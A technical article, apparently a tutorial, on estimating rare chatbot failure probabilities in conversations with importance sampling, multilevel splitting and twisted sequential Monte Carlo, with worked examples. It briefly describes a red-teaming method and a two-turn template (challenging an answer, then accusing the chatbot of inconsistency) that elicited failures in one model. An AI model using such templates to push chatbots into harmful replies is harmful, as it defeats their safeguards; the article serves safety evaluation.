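# Sequential Monte Carlo with learned twist functions for estimating rare chatbot failures in conversation

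## The probability that a conversation ends in failure, and why counting rarely measures it

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo is a statistical method for estimating the probability of events too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. In AI safety, it is used to estimate how often a chatbot fails, for instance by giving instructions for a weapon. A chatbot's language model writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution. The same question can therefore get a harmless answer a hundred thousand times and a harmful one the next time. The method builds many samples in parallel, copies those that a trained predictor rates as more likely to end in failure, drops others, and corrects the final estimate for this selection. The published tests apply it token by token to a single response to a fixed prompt. Applying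 it turn by turn to whole conversations is largely an extrapolation from those tests.

### What the failure probability depends on

The starting state of a test conversation is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot) and any user profile or stored memory. A second language model, the user simulator, writes the user's first message. The chatbot replies, and the two alternate for a fixed number of turns T. At the end a judge, which may be a classifier, a written rule or another language model, marks the conversation as a failure or not.

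Together these choices determine one probability distribution over finished conversations, the base distribution p₀. Write x for a finished conversation and φ(x) for the judge's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise; φ is called the potential. The failure probability is the average verdict over the base distribution:

p = Σₓ p₀(x) φ(x)

Some judges return a severity score between 0 and 1. The same formula then gives the expected severity instead of a probability, so we restrict φ to 0 or 1 in what follows.

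*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the single-reply version of this definition: the probability that a judge flags the model's answer to a given query. It also defines a multi-turn version with a user simulator, but its experiments cover only single-turn queries because of the computation required. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) studies whole conversations, using the probability that the judge flags at least one reply in n turns. It draws the user's messages from a fixed set of queries linked by similarity of meaning, rather than from a simulator that writes freely. In one variant, the next query moves closer to the harmful target if the chatbot answered the previous one, and tends to move further away if it refused.

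A failure probability p means little unless it is reported with everything it depends on, since changing one factor, such as the wording of a query or the sampling settings, can change p greatly. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to trick the chatbot. For one query, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model was 5 × 10⁻¹², but for the worst paraphrase it was 1.5 × 10⁻³. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures (the temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). They saw no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

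The number of turns belongs in the definition because a longer conversation has more chances to go wrong. *TRACE* (2026) derives that if the chance of failure at each turn, given no earlier failure, is at least p_min, then the chance of at least one failure in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p_min)ᵀ. With p_min at 10⁻⁵ and 20 turns, this lower bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, roughly twenty times the bound for one turn.

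### Why a small p matters

OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users of its chatbot ChatGPT. This figure probably somewhat overstates the number of people, since one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* noted in December 2026. If each user had one conversation a week, 12,000 conversations would fail each week at a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, and 12 would still fail at 10⁻⁸.

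If each of n independent conversations fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The two are easy to confuse, and Angell and colleagues treat them as equal in their example of a million queries a day, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. The expected number there is one failure a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63 percent.

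Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Small samples can miss failures. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta had trained to refuse them. When they took the model's single most predictable answer to each query, 1.6 percent of the queries got a harmful reply, but 74 percent got at least one when they drew 10,000 random answers to each.

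### Counting failures

The obvious way to estimate p, called naive Monte Carlo, is to run n independent conversations and report the fraction that fail. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible runs of the procedure equals p, but the estimate from a single run can still be far from p.

Each conversation contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. Such a variable has variance p(1 − p), and the mean of n independent ones has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard deviation of the estimate, and dividing by p gives the relative error:

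relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

When p is small, the relative standard error is very nearly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. The precision of a count therefore depends almost entirely on the number of failures in the sample, rather than the number of harmless conversations.

If p = 10⁻⁵, a relative error of 30 percent requires n = 0.99999/(10⁻⁵ × 0.09), or about 1.1 million conversations, of which about 11 would fail. This is a loose target, since estimates between 0.7 and 1.3 times the truth would count as typical. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also arrive at about a million samples for an event this rare. A relative error of 10 percent requires ten million conversations. In each one, both sides must be generated and a judge run at the end.

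With fewer conversations, the estimate is mostly noise. In 100,000 conversations with the same p, the expected number of failures is one. About 37 percent of such runs contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. Another 37 percent contain exactly one and give the correct estimate, and the remaining 26 percent overestimate p by a factor of two or more. The tester cannot tell from the count whether the estimate is accurate. For rarer events, an estimate of zero becomes almost certain. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes experiments on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, using a budget of about 65,000 model runs. At a probability of 10⁻⁷, that many runs would produce at least one hit less than 1 percent of the time.

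### What a clean test shows

A run without failures still puts an upper bound on the failure probability. If that probability is p, the chance that n independent conversations all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

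*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, a 2026 engineering paper unconnected with safety, used language models to turn plain descriptions into a formal modelling language and reported no failures in 604 cases. It put the failure rate for cases drawn from the same mixture below about 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is roughly 3/n for n cases. The numerator depends on the type of interval and the confidence level. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which splits the permitted chance of error equally between its two ends. With no failures, its upper end is about 5.3/n at the 99 percent confidence they chose for their example, and would be about 3.7/n at 95 percent.

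These bounds are weak for a chatbot with a very large user base. Ten thousand conversations without a failure give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, that is compatible with anywhere from zero to 360,000 failures a week. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, a sample of that size has only a one in twenty chance of containing no failures.

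### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

When failures are hard to find by chance, testers can use red-teaming, in which people or programs search for any input that makes the chatbot fail. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to write the user's side of a conversation with several turns. Against one target, Qwen-8B, all the two-turn failures the method found followed the same template, in which the user challenges the chatbot's answer with an alternative, then accuses it of having said two different things.

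A developer can use such a result to repair the model, but it doesn't show how often real users, or a user simulator built to resemble them, would write those two messages, or how many failures arise in other ways. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding an input that elicits a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. Wang and colleagues argue that in a large enough space of conversations, a tester can find a catastrophic one for any language model, so the existence of one is no basis for comparing models. Their argument seems right for models that sample at random, since training rarely reduces the probability of an output to exactly zero.

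A frequency can also be known without an example. ARC describes a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces one particular string, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of that string's probability, about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Estimators that work by sampling cannot use this method, so they have to find failures and track how much more often their samples fail than samples from the base distribution would.

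### Importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps that account. Instead of drawing conversations from the base distribution p₀, the tester draws them from another distribution q, the proposal, under which failures are common. Each sample then gets an importance weight p₀(x)/q(x), and the estimate is the average of weight times verdict:

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [p₀(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] φ(xᵢ)

A one-step example shows how this works. Suppose a chatbot can give only three replies to a message: a harmless one and two different failures, A and B. Its true failure probability is 0.0008 + 0.0002 = 0.001. The table shows two proposals that each produce a failure half the time.

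| Reply | φ | Base probability | Even proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0.9990 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0.5 | 1.998 |
| Failure A | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.499 | 0.0016 |
| Failure B | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

Under the even proposal, half of the samples are harmless and contribute 0, and the other half contribute 0.002 each, so the average is 0.001, the correct probability. Other proposals are also correct on average. A conversation x is drawn with probability q(x) and contributes p₀(x)φ(x)/q(x), so q(x) cancels and the expected contribution is p₀(x)φ(x). Summing this over all conversations gives p. The even proposal gives a relative error of 10 percent with 100 samples, while naive Monte Carlo would need 99,900 samples for the same error.

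The cancellation works only where q(x) is above zero. Angell and colleagues require the proposal to be able to produce everything the base model can. Yang and colleagues give a weaker condition that is enough for this estimate, which is that the proposal can produce every failure with positive probability under the base distribution. If the proposal never gave reply B, the estimate would converge to 0.0008, however many samples the tester drew.

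A proposal can meet the condition and still give a poor estimate. The lopsided proposal can produce B, so its estimate is unbiased. But in about nine of every ten runs of 100 samples, B never appears. The estimate is then near 0.0008, every observed failure has the same weight, and nothing in the run indicates a problem. When B appears once, its weight of 0.2 raises the estimate to about 0.0028. These errors cancel on average over all runs, but reducing the relative error to 10 percent takes about 4,000 samples, forty times as many as with the even proposal.

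Yang and colleagues split the variance along these lines. If r is the proposal's own failure rate, the squared relative error of one sample is (1 − r)/r + χ²/r. The first term reflects how scarce failures still are under the proposal. In the second, χ² measures how far the proposal distorts the relative frequencies of different failures. Both proposals in the table have r = 0.5, so the scarcity term is 1 for each, while the distortion term is 0 for the even proposal and about 39 for the lopsided one. The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in exactly their base proportions. Every sample would then carry the weight p, so one sample would be enough, but the tester would already need to know p to construct this proposal.

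In practice the tester has to approximate it. Angell and colleagues built their proposal by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to make refusals less likely, and they report that its estimates match brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That comparison is most reliable for the less rare failures. The brute-force counts used 10,000 samples per query, so by the formula above their relative error is about 32 percent at p = 10⁻³ and 100 percent at 10⁻⁴. The main comparison also excludes queries with a brute-force count of zero.

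Longer conversations make the weights harder to control. The proposal acts at every step, and the final weight is the product of the ratios from all the steps. If each ratio is 10 percent too high, the product after 100 steps is too high by a factor of nearly 14,000, and a few samples can then dominate the average. Sequential Monte Carlo resamples at intermediate points, copying conversation prefixes with large weights and dropping many of those with small ones.

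## Particles, weights and resampling

Importance sampling deteriorates faster over a long sequence when the weights spread more widely at each step. The relative second moment measures this spread. It is the average of the squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. It equals 1 when all samples get the same weight, and 1.5 when, for example, a third of the samples get weight 0 and the rest get 1.5. If the steps are independent, their second moments multiply, so twenty steps like the one in the example give 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and only about one sample in 3,300 still has a weight above zero. The squared relative error of an average over n samples is the second moment minus 1, divided by n, so a relative error of 10 percent would take about 330,000 samples.

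*A Tutorial on Particle Filtering and Smoothing* (Doucet and Johansen, 2008) gives a longer example with 1,000 independent steps. The target at each step is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proposal is a slightly wider one with a standard deviation of 1.2. (The tutorial prints 1.2 as the variance, but its results match a standard deviation of 1.2.) Importance sampling would need about 2 × 10²³ samples for a relative error of 10 percent. The tutorial gives a figure of about 10⁴ for sequential Monte Carlo, though its formula gives about 5,000.

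Importance sampling multiplies the weights along each sample, then averages the products. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the error by reversing this order: it averages the weights across all K samples at each step, then multiplies the averages. In the twenty-step case, each average has a squared relative error of 0.5/K. These errors add up to roughly 10/K, so 1,000 samples are enough for a relative error of 10 percent.

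Averaging first is simple here because the steps are independent. In a conversation, the weight at one step depends on what came before, so the algorithm has to resample before the next step, which means redistributing its samples in proportion to their weights.

### The algorithm

A step can be one token or one conversation turn; xₜ denotes step t, and x₁:ₜ denotes the prefix ending with that step. The method uses a series of targets γ₁, γ₂, …, γ_T, where γₜ assigns a nonnegative number to every prefix of length t. The tester chooses all of them except the last, which is fixed at γ_T(x) = p₀(x)φ(x), the base probability of the finished conversation times the judge's verdict. Zₜ is the sum of γₜ over all prefixes of length t, so Z_T is the failure probability p.

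The algorithm grows K prefixes, called particles, in parallel. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, set it out for language models as a loop:

1. Extend each particle by drawing its next step from the proposal q(xₜ | x₁:ₜ₋₁).
2. Compute each particle's incremental weight, with γ₀ = 1:

   wₜ = γₜ(x₁:ₜ) / [γₜ₋₁(x₁:ₜ₋₁) q(xₜ | x₁:ₜ₋₁)]

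3. Record the average of the K weights.
4. Draw K new particles from the old ones, with replacement, each with a chance proportional to its weight. Then return to the first step.

After step T, the estimate is the product of all the recorded averages:

p̂ = ∏ₜ₌₁ᵀ (1/K) Σₖ wₜᵏ

where wₜᵏ is the weight of particle k at step t. Each average estimates the ratio Zₜ/Zₜ₋₁. When the ratios are multiplied together, everything cancels except Z_T/Z₀, and since Z₀ = 1 that leaves p. The product has to include step T, because the judge's verdict enters only there. Zhao and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased whatever the intermediate targets.

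The intermediate targets affect how much the estimate varies from run to run. Suppose a tester sets γₜ to the base probability of the prefix and also draws from the base distribution. Every weight before the last step is then 1, resampling favors no prefix over another, and the last average is the fraction of particles that failed, just as in naive Monte Carlo. A more useful target multiplies the base probability by a twist function ψₜ, an estimate of how likely the prefix is to end in failure. If the proposal is still the base distribution, the incremental weight becomes ψₜ/ψₜ₋₁, the factor by which the latest step changed that estimate. Doucet and Johansen advise that the variance will be reasonable only if successive targets differ little from each other, so a useful twist function should change gradually as a conversation moves toward failure.

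### An example with four particles

The table shows a run with invented numbers, four particles and three chatbot replies. The proposal is the base distribution, and ψ₀ = 1. At the third step, the judge's verdict replaces the twist value.

| Step | Prefix | Twist value or verdict | Incremental weight | Share of total weight | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62.5% | 3 |
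| 1 | b | 0.01 | 0.01 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1 | c | 0.01 | 0.01 | 12.5% | 1 |
| 1 | d | 0.01 | 0.01 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 2 | a, first copy | 0.20 | 4 | 80% | 3 |
| 2 | a, second copy | 0.02 | 0.4 | 8% | 1 |
| 2 | a, third copy | 0.02 | 0.4 | 8% | 0 |
| 2 | c | 0.002 | 0.2 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | One continuation of a, first copy | 1 | 5 | – | – |
| 3 | The other three | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The three averages are 0.02, 1.25 and 1.25, and their product gives an estimate of about 0.031. One of the four finished conversations failed, but reporting a 25 percent failure rate would ignore how those conversations were selected.

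On average, this correction keeps each prefix's total weight the same, as the first resampling shows. Prefix c had a weight of 0.01, which was 12.5 percent of the total, so it could expect half a copy among the four places. Each copy gets the average weight, 0.02, so c's expected weight after resampling was 0.01, the same as before. Prefix a could expect two and a half copies, for an expected weight of 0.05, which also matched its earlier weight.

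A misleading twist value makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the failure had come instead from the particle that descended from the second copy of a, which had a twist value of only 0.02. Its final weight would have been 1/0.02 = 50, and the estimate would have been 0.31, ten times as high.

### Which particles to copy, and when

Multinomial resampling, the simplest method and the one Zhao and colleagues use, makes K independent draws. A good particle can therefore disappear by bad luck, as *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) points out. Prefix a, with 62.5 percent of the weight, would have had a 2 percent chance of getting no copies (0.375⁴).

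Systematic resampling uses a single random number for the whole population. It lays the particles' shares end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and places K evenly spaced pointers along it, with the first at a random position between 0 and 1/K. Each particle gets one copy for every pointer that lands in its share. In the example, only two outcomes are possible at the first step. If the first pointer falls below 0.125, a gets three copies and c gets one, as in the table. Otherwise, a gets two copies, and b and d get one each.

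Two other schemes lie between these. Residual resampling gives each particle the whole-number part of its expected number of copies, then fills the remaining places at random. Stratified resampling places one pointer independently in each of K equal intervals. Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2005) prove in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* that neither ever adds more variance than multinomial resampling. *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling* (2024) reports that empirical studies consistently favour the alternatives to multinomial resampling.

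Systematic resampling is the most widely used scheme, but it has no such guarantee. Douc and colleagues construct a counterexample with two kinds of particle that strictly alternate. If one kind holds three quarters of the weight, the pointers line up with the pattern, and that kind gets either half of the places or all of them. The standard deviation of its share is 0.25 however many particles there are. With multinomial resampling and 1,000 particles, it would be about 0.014. Shuffling the particles before resampling removes the problem in this example, and Douc and colleagues think such cases are probably rare. The theory is still less settled than for the other schemes. *Central limit theorem for the stratified resampling mechanism* (2023) cites another counterexample by Gerber and colleagues in which systematic resampling fails to converge in a standard technical sense.

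All of these schemes add some noise at the moment they are applied, and a particle with a low weight now might have earned a high one later. It is therefore common to resample only when the weights have become very unequal. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / Σₖ Wₖ²

where Wₖ is particle k's share of the total weight. The ESS equals K when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle holds all the weight. Doucet and Johansen give K/2 as the typical threshold. In the example, the ESS is 2.3 after the first reply, so with a threshold of 2 the tester would not have resampled there, and b and d would have survived to a second reply. When the algorithm skips a resampling step, each particle keeps its weight and multiplies it by the next one. The estimate then uses the average of these products, taken at the next resampling step or at the end.

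A high ESS does not prove that a run went well. Doucet and Johansen note that it is easy to build a bad sampler with balanced weights, because a proposal that almost never reaches the region that matters can still produce samples with similar weights, as the lopsided proposal did in the three-reply example.

### Loss of ancestors

All four finished conversations in the four-particle run start with the same first reply because they all descend from prefix a. Prefixes b and d disappeared at the first resampling and c at the second. Doucet and Johansen point out that, for any early step, repeated resampling eventually leaves only descendants of a single prefix from that step. Using more particles or resampling less often only delays this.

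A thousand failing conversations at the end of a run may share one opening, so they are poor evidence about how failures typically begin. They are also not independent observations, so the spread between several separate runs is a better guide to the estimate's error than the spread within one run.

The estimate of p suffers less, because the algorithm recorded the early averages while the early prefixes were still varied. Doucet and Johansen show that the estimate's squared relative error grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided that the state at one step has little influence on what happens much later. That condition is plausible for a moving aircraft or a queue but doubtful for a conversation, since a chatbot normally takes the earlier turns as input for each reply, and a role-play set up in the first message can shape the last one. If one opening in ten thousand accounts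 for most failures and the initial particles do not include it, later resampling cannot add it.

The copies made in resampling are useful only if they go on to differ. Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993), in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, warned that if the simulated system has no randomness, all the particles may rapidly collapse to a single value. If a chatbot and a user simulator both always picked their most likely token, all copies of a prefix would continue identically. The tester therefore needs to be able to save a conversation partway through and restart it several times with fresh random draws.

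### Searching for failures

Several common ways of generating text also keep some candidates and discard others. Best-of-K selection generates K complete replies and returns the one with the highest score. Beam search extends a set of prefixes step by step and always keeps the highest-scoring ones. Tree search explores a branching set of continuations and uses most of its computation on the branches that look best. All three can find a failure, sometimes faster than sequential Monte Carlo, but they are not designed to estimate its probability.

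At the first step of the example, a beam search with room for one prefix would have kept a and permanently discarded b, c and d. Its output would not have accounted for any failures that might have followed from them. In sequential Monte Carlo, each of those three prefixes had a known chance of survival and would have received a larger weight if it survived.

If the tester can compute the base probability of each distinct failing output that a search finds, the sum of those probabilities is a lower bound on p. The true value may be far larger, because the search may have missed a vast number of failing outputs. Best-of-K starts from K ordinary samples, so the tester could estimate p by counting the failures among them, which is the same as naive Monte Carlo.

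### From nuclear shielding to particle filters

The practice of copying promising samples and dropping others dates from the early years of computing. In *Monte Carlo*, a draft book chapter for the RAND Corporation, Kahn and Mann (1957) credit the idea to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam and say it arose from problems of particle diffusion. A typical problem was to calculate how likely a nuclear particle is to get through a shield. When a simulated particle entered an interesting region, the calculation split it into n independent particles, each with 1/n of the original weight. In uninteresting regions, it killed particles at random and gave the survivors extra weight, a procedure von Neumann and Ulam named Russian roulette.

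Kahn and Mann also explain when splitting is preferable to importance sampling. Importance sampling forces samples into the interesting regions, which is hard to do if a complicated process generates the samples and nobody can write down their distribution. With splitting, one waits to see where a sample goes and then decides how much effort to spend on it. This makes splitting attractive for testing a chatbot, because the tester can select among the conversations it produces without changing how the chatbot samples.

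Multilevel splitting applies the same idea to a series of thresholds. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) analyses the method with examples from queues. To estimate the chance that a queue reaches a great length before it empties, they set intermediate lengths and split a simulated path each time it reached a new one. The estimate is the number of paths that reached the final length, divided by the number that would have done so if none had failed on the way. If a path has probability r of getting from one threshold to the next, the best number of copies is about 1/r, which keeps the population roughly constant. The population grows rapidly if there are more copies and dies out if there are fewer.

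A modern version fixes the number of paths at each level instead. López and Azarbahram (2026) use it in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* to estimate how often a wireless network fails to recover from a disruption. They start M simulations at each level, record the fraction that reach the next, and multiply the fractions. This is the algorithm above with incremental weights of 1 for paths that reach the next level and 0 for the rest, so the average weight at each level is the fraction of paths that reach the next.

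López and Azarbahram also give an approximate formula for the squared relative error, which sums (1 − r)/(rM) over the levels. Suppose a failure with probability 10⁻⁵ divides into five levels, each with r = 0.1. The sum is 45/M, so 500 simulations per level, or 2,500 partial runs in all, give a relative error of 30 percent. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 1.1 million complete conversations for the same precision. This comparison overstates the advantage of splitting, because the formula ignores the dependence that resampling creates between levels. It also assumes that someone has found five levels that a conversation must pass through before it fails.

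Particle filters were developed for a different problem, tracking something that moves as noisy measurements of it arrive. Doucet, Godsill and Andrieu (2000) trace sequential Monte Carlo methods in control engineering back to the 1960s and 1970s, and suggest that researchers largely neglected them at the time because computers were too slow. Gordon and colleagues' 1993 paper introduced the bootstrap filter, which made resampling a routine part of each step. The filter moves each particle forward at random, weights it by how well it fits the latest measurement, and then resamples. On a strongly nonlinear test problem, the 95 percent ranges from the extended Kalman filter, then the standard method, contained the true value only about 30 percent of the time. The bootstrap filter, with 500 particles, stayed close to the true value at most steps.

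A particle filter gets a new measurement at every step, and multilevel splitting has intermediate thresholds. A judge that marks only finished conversations provides neither, so there is nothing to base the weights on until the last step. The later auxiliary particle filter, as Doucet and Johansen describe it, looks one step ahead by also weighting each particle by a prediction of how well it will fit the next measurement. A twist function extends this prediction to the end of the conversation.

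## Twist functions: predicting from a prefix whether the failure will follow

A twist function predicts from each prefix whether the failure will follow, so useful resampling can begin before the judge's verdict. The term comes from the theory of rare events, where "twisting" a random process means reweighting its transitions with a nonnegative function. Whiteley and Lee applied it to particle filters in *Twisted particle filters* (2012). In *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026), Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues used twists to make a language model's output fit a required format. They note that twists do not change the final target and only bring information about it into earlier steps.

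### A conversation that can drift

This invented example is small enough to work out exactly. A conversation is either ordinary (O) or drifted (D), for instance into a role-play in which the chatbot is less careful. It starts in O. At each turn, an ordinary conversation drifts with probability 0.01, and a drifted one returns to O with probability 0.5. After turn 3, a drifted conversation contains a failure with probability 0.02, and an ordinary one never does. The potential φ is this probability, 0.02 or 0, rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

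| State after turns 1, 2 and 3 | Base probability | Potential | Contribution to p | Share of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, D, D | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 14.5% |
| O, D, D | 0.00495 | 0.02 | 0.000099 | 28.6% |
| O, O, D | 0.009801 | 0.02 | 0.000196 | 56.6% |
| D, O, D | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0.3% |
| Any path ending in O | 0.982699 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The contributions add up to p = 0.000346. Only 1.7 percent of conversations end in D, so a tester who samples from the base distribution and averages the potentials needs about 5,680 conversations for a relative error of 10 percent.

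### The optimal twist

The twisted targets are, as before, γₜ(x₁:ₜ) = p₀(x₁:ₜ) ψₜ(x₁:ₜ) at every step but the last.

Zhao and colleagues show that the best possible twist is the expected potential given the prefix, when the rest of the conversation comes from the base distribution:

ψ*ₜ(x₁:ₜ) = Σ p₀(xₜ₊₁:T | x₁:ₜ) φ(x₁:T)

The sum runs over all ways of finishing the conversation. If the potential is a yes-or-no verdict, ψ* is the probability that a conversation starting with this prefix ends in failure. Multiplying ψ* by p₀(x₁:ₜ) gives the total contribution to p of conversations that begin with this prefix. Particles distributed according to these targets therefore have the same mixture of openings as the failures.

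The optimal twist also satisfies a recursion, since the chance of failure now is the average of the chances one step later:

ψ*ₜ(x₁:ₜ) = Σ p₀(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ) ψ*ₜ₊₁(x₁:ₜ₊₁), starting from ψ*_T = φ

In the drift example, we can compute the twists this way, working backward from turn 3. After turn 2, a drifted conversation has a twist of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, and an ordinary one has a twist of 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. After turn 1, the twist is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0051 for a drifted conversation and 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0002 = 0.000298 for an ordinary one.

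| Point in the conversation | Twist if drifted | Twist if ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.000346 |
| After turn 1 | 0.0051 | 0.000298 |
| After turn 2 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| After turn 3 (the potential) | 0.02 | 0 |

The value at the start is p itself, so anyone who could compute the optimal twist would not need to sample. *Monte Carlo twisting for particle filters* (2022) makes the general point that computing the optimal twists is as hard as the original problem. The example is easy only because it has two states. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) computed the exact probability that a small model writes a word from a list of mostly swear words. Even with the output limited to two tokens, the calculation had to cover about 50,000 possible first tokens. A third token would have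 multiplied the work by roughly 50,000.

In practice, a twist is an approximation, usually a neural network trained on sampled text. Only the ratios between its values for prefixes of the same length matter. If its values after turn 1 are all a hundred times too high, the weights at turn 1 are a hundred times too high and those at turn 2 a hundred times too low, so the error cancels. The twist's value for a drifted conversation has to be about 17 times its value for an ordinary one after turn 1, and about 50 times after turn 2.

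### Sampling toward the failure

With twisted targets, the incremental weight for any proposal q is

wₜ = [p₀(xₜ | x₁:ₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁:ₜ₋₁)] × [ψₜ(x₁:ₜ) / ψₜ₋₁(x₁:ₜ₋₁)]

where ψ₀ = 1 and φ takes the place of ψ_T at the last step. The first factor corrects for sampling from q, and the second is the change in the forecast.

The tester can choose q so that these two factors offset each other. Averaged over the possible next steps from a given prefix, the weight is always Σ p₀(xₜ | x₁:ₜ₋₁) ψₜ(x₁:ₜ) / ψₜ₋₁(x₁:ₜ₋₁), because q cancels. What q does affect is how far individual weights scatter around that average. The scatter disappears if q samples each next step in proportion to its base probability times its twist value:

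q(xₜ | x₁:ₜ₋₁) = p₀(xₜ | x₁:ₜ₋₁) ψₜ(x₁:ₜ) / Σ p₀(xₜ | x₁:ₜ₋₁) ψₜ(x₁:ₜ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all possible next steps. This is the twist-induced proposal. Substituting it into the weight leaves exactly the average above, whichever step the sampler happens to draw. No other proposal has a lower variance for one step. For algorithms that resample only every few steps, the best proposal has to weigh several steps jointly, and Zhao and colleagues note that its normalizing sum is then usually out of reach.

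With the optimal twists, the proposal changes the drift example a good deal:

| Current position | Base chance of being drifted after the next turn | Chance under the twist-induced proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0.147 |
| Ordinary after turn 1 | 0.01 | 0.336 |
| Drifted after turn 1 | 0.5 | 0.980 |
| Ordinary after turn 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Drifted after turn 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first entry is 0.01 × 0.0051 / 0.000346 = 0.147. The proposal drifts at turn 1 in about one run in seven, because 85 percent of failures come from conversations that are still ordinary after that turn. It always ends in D, as every failure does.

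Every sample now has the same total weight. For the path O, O, D, the proposal's probability is 0.853 × 0.664 × 1 = 0.566, and the contribution to p was 0.000196, so the weight is 0.000196/0.566 = 0.000346. The path D, D, D also gives 0.00005/0.1445 = 0.000346. This always happens with optimal twists because the recursion makes the sum Σ p₀ψ*ₜ equal to ψ*ₜ₋₁, so the incremental weight is p at the first step and 1 at every later step. A single particle therefore gives p exactly, and the estimate has zero variance.

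This is the ideal proposal from importance sampling, built one step at a time. A nearly correct twist closely approximates this proposal and gives nearly equal weights.

The approximation is practical for tokens. The proposal needs a twist value for every token in the vocabulary, and Zhao and colleagues design the twist network so that one pass produces all of them. The last token is an exception, because the judge is usually a separate model and running it on every possible ending would take a lot of compute. They train a substitute ψ_T to guide the last draw, then run the judge only on the K finished samples and correct the weights for the difference. A whole reply has far too many possible wordings to compute a twist value for each, so sampling turns needs other methods.

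### Good twists need a good proposal

A tester can also keep the base distribution as the proposal and use the twists only for resampling, as in the four-particle example. The estimate then no longer has zero variance, even with perfect twists. In the drift example, which is a bad case for this method, Doucet and Johansen's variance formula for large numbers of particles implies that optimal twists with the base proposal need about 6,800 particles for a relative error of 10 percent, while naive Monte Carlo needs 5,680 conversations.

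The last turn is the problem because more than half of all failures drift only then. A conversation that is still ordinary before that turn drifts with probability 0.01, however carefully the algorithm chose it. There is nothing left to resample after the last turn, and the earlier resampling has added noise. This version of the method would work much better for a failure that builds up over many turns than for one that happens in a single reply.

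Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, give a general result on how closely the samples from sequential Monte Carlo follow the ideal distribution when the base model is the proposal. In their bound, the number of particles needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of steps, multiplied by two other quantities. The first is the largest factor by which a single step can raise the true chance of success, which is 100 in the drift example (from 0.0002 to 0.02). The second measures how far the approximate twisted targets are from the optimal ones. They also show that even with a perfect twist, the number of particles must grow at least with the square root of the number of steps. Their results are about the samples, not the estimate of p, but large single-step increases in the chance of success make both less accurate.

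### What a wrong twist does

Now suppose that after both turn 1 and turn 2, the twist value is 1 for a drifted conversation (D) and 0.001 for an ordinary one (O), which means the drifted conversation is rated 1,000 times as dangerous. Under the resulting proposal, a conversation drifts at turn 1 with probability 0.91, and about 91 percent of all samples follow the path D, D, D.

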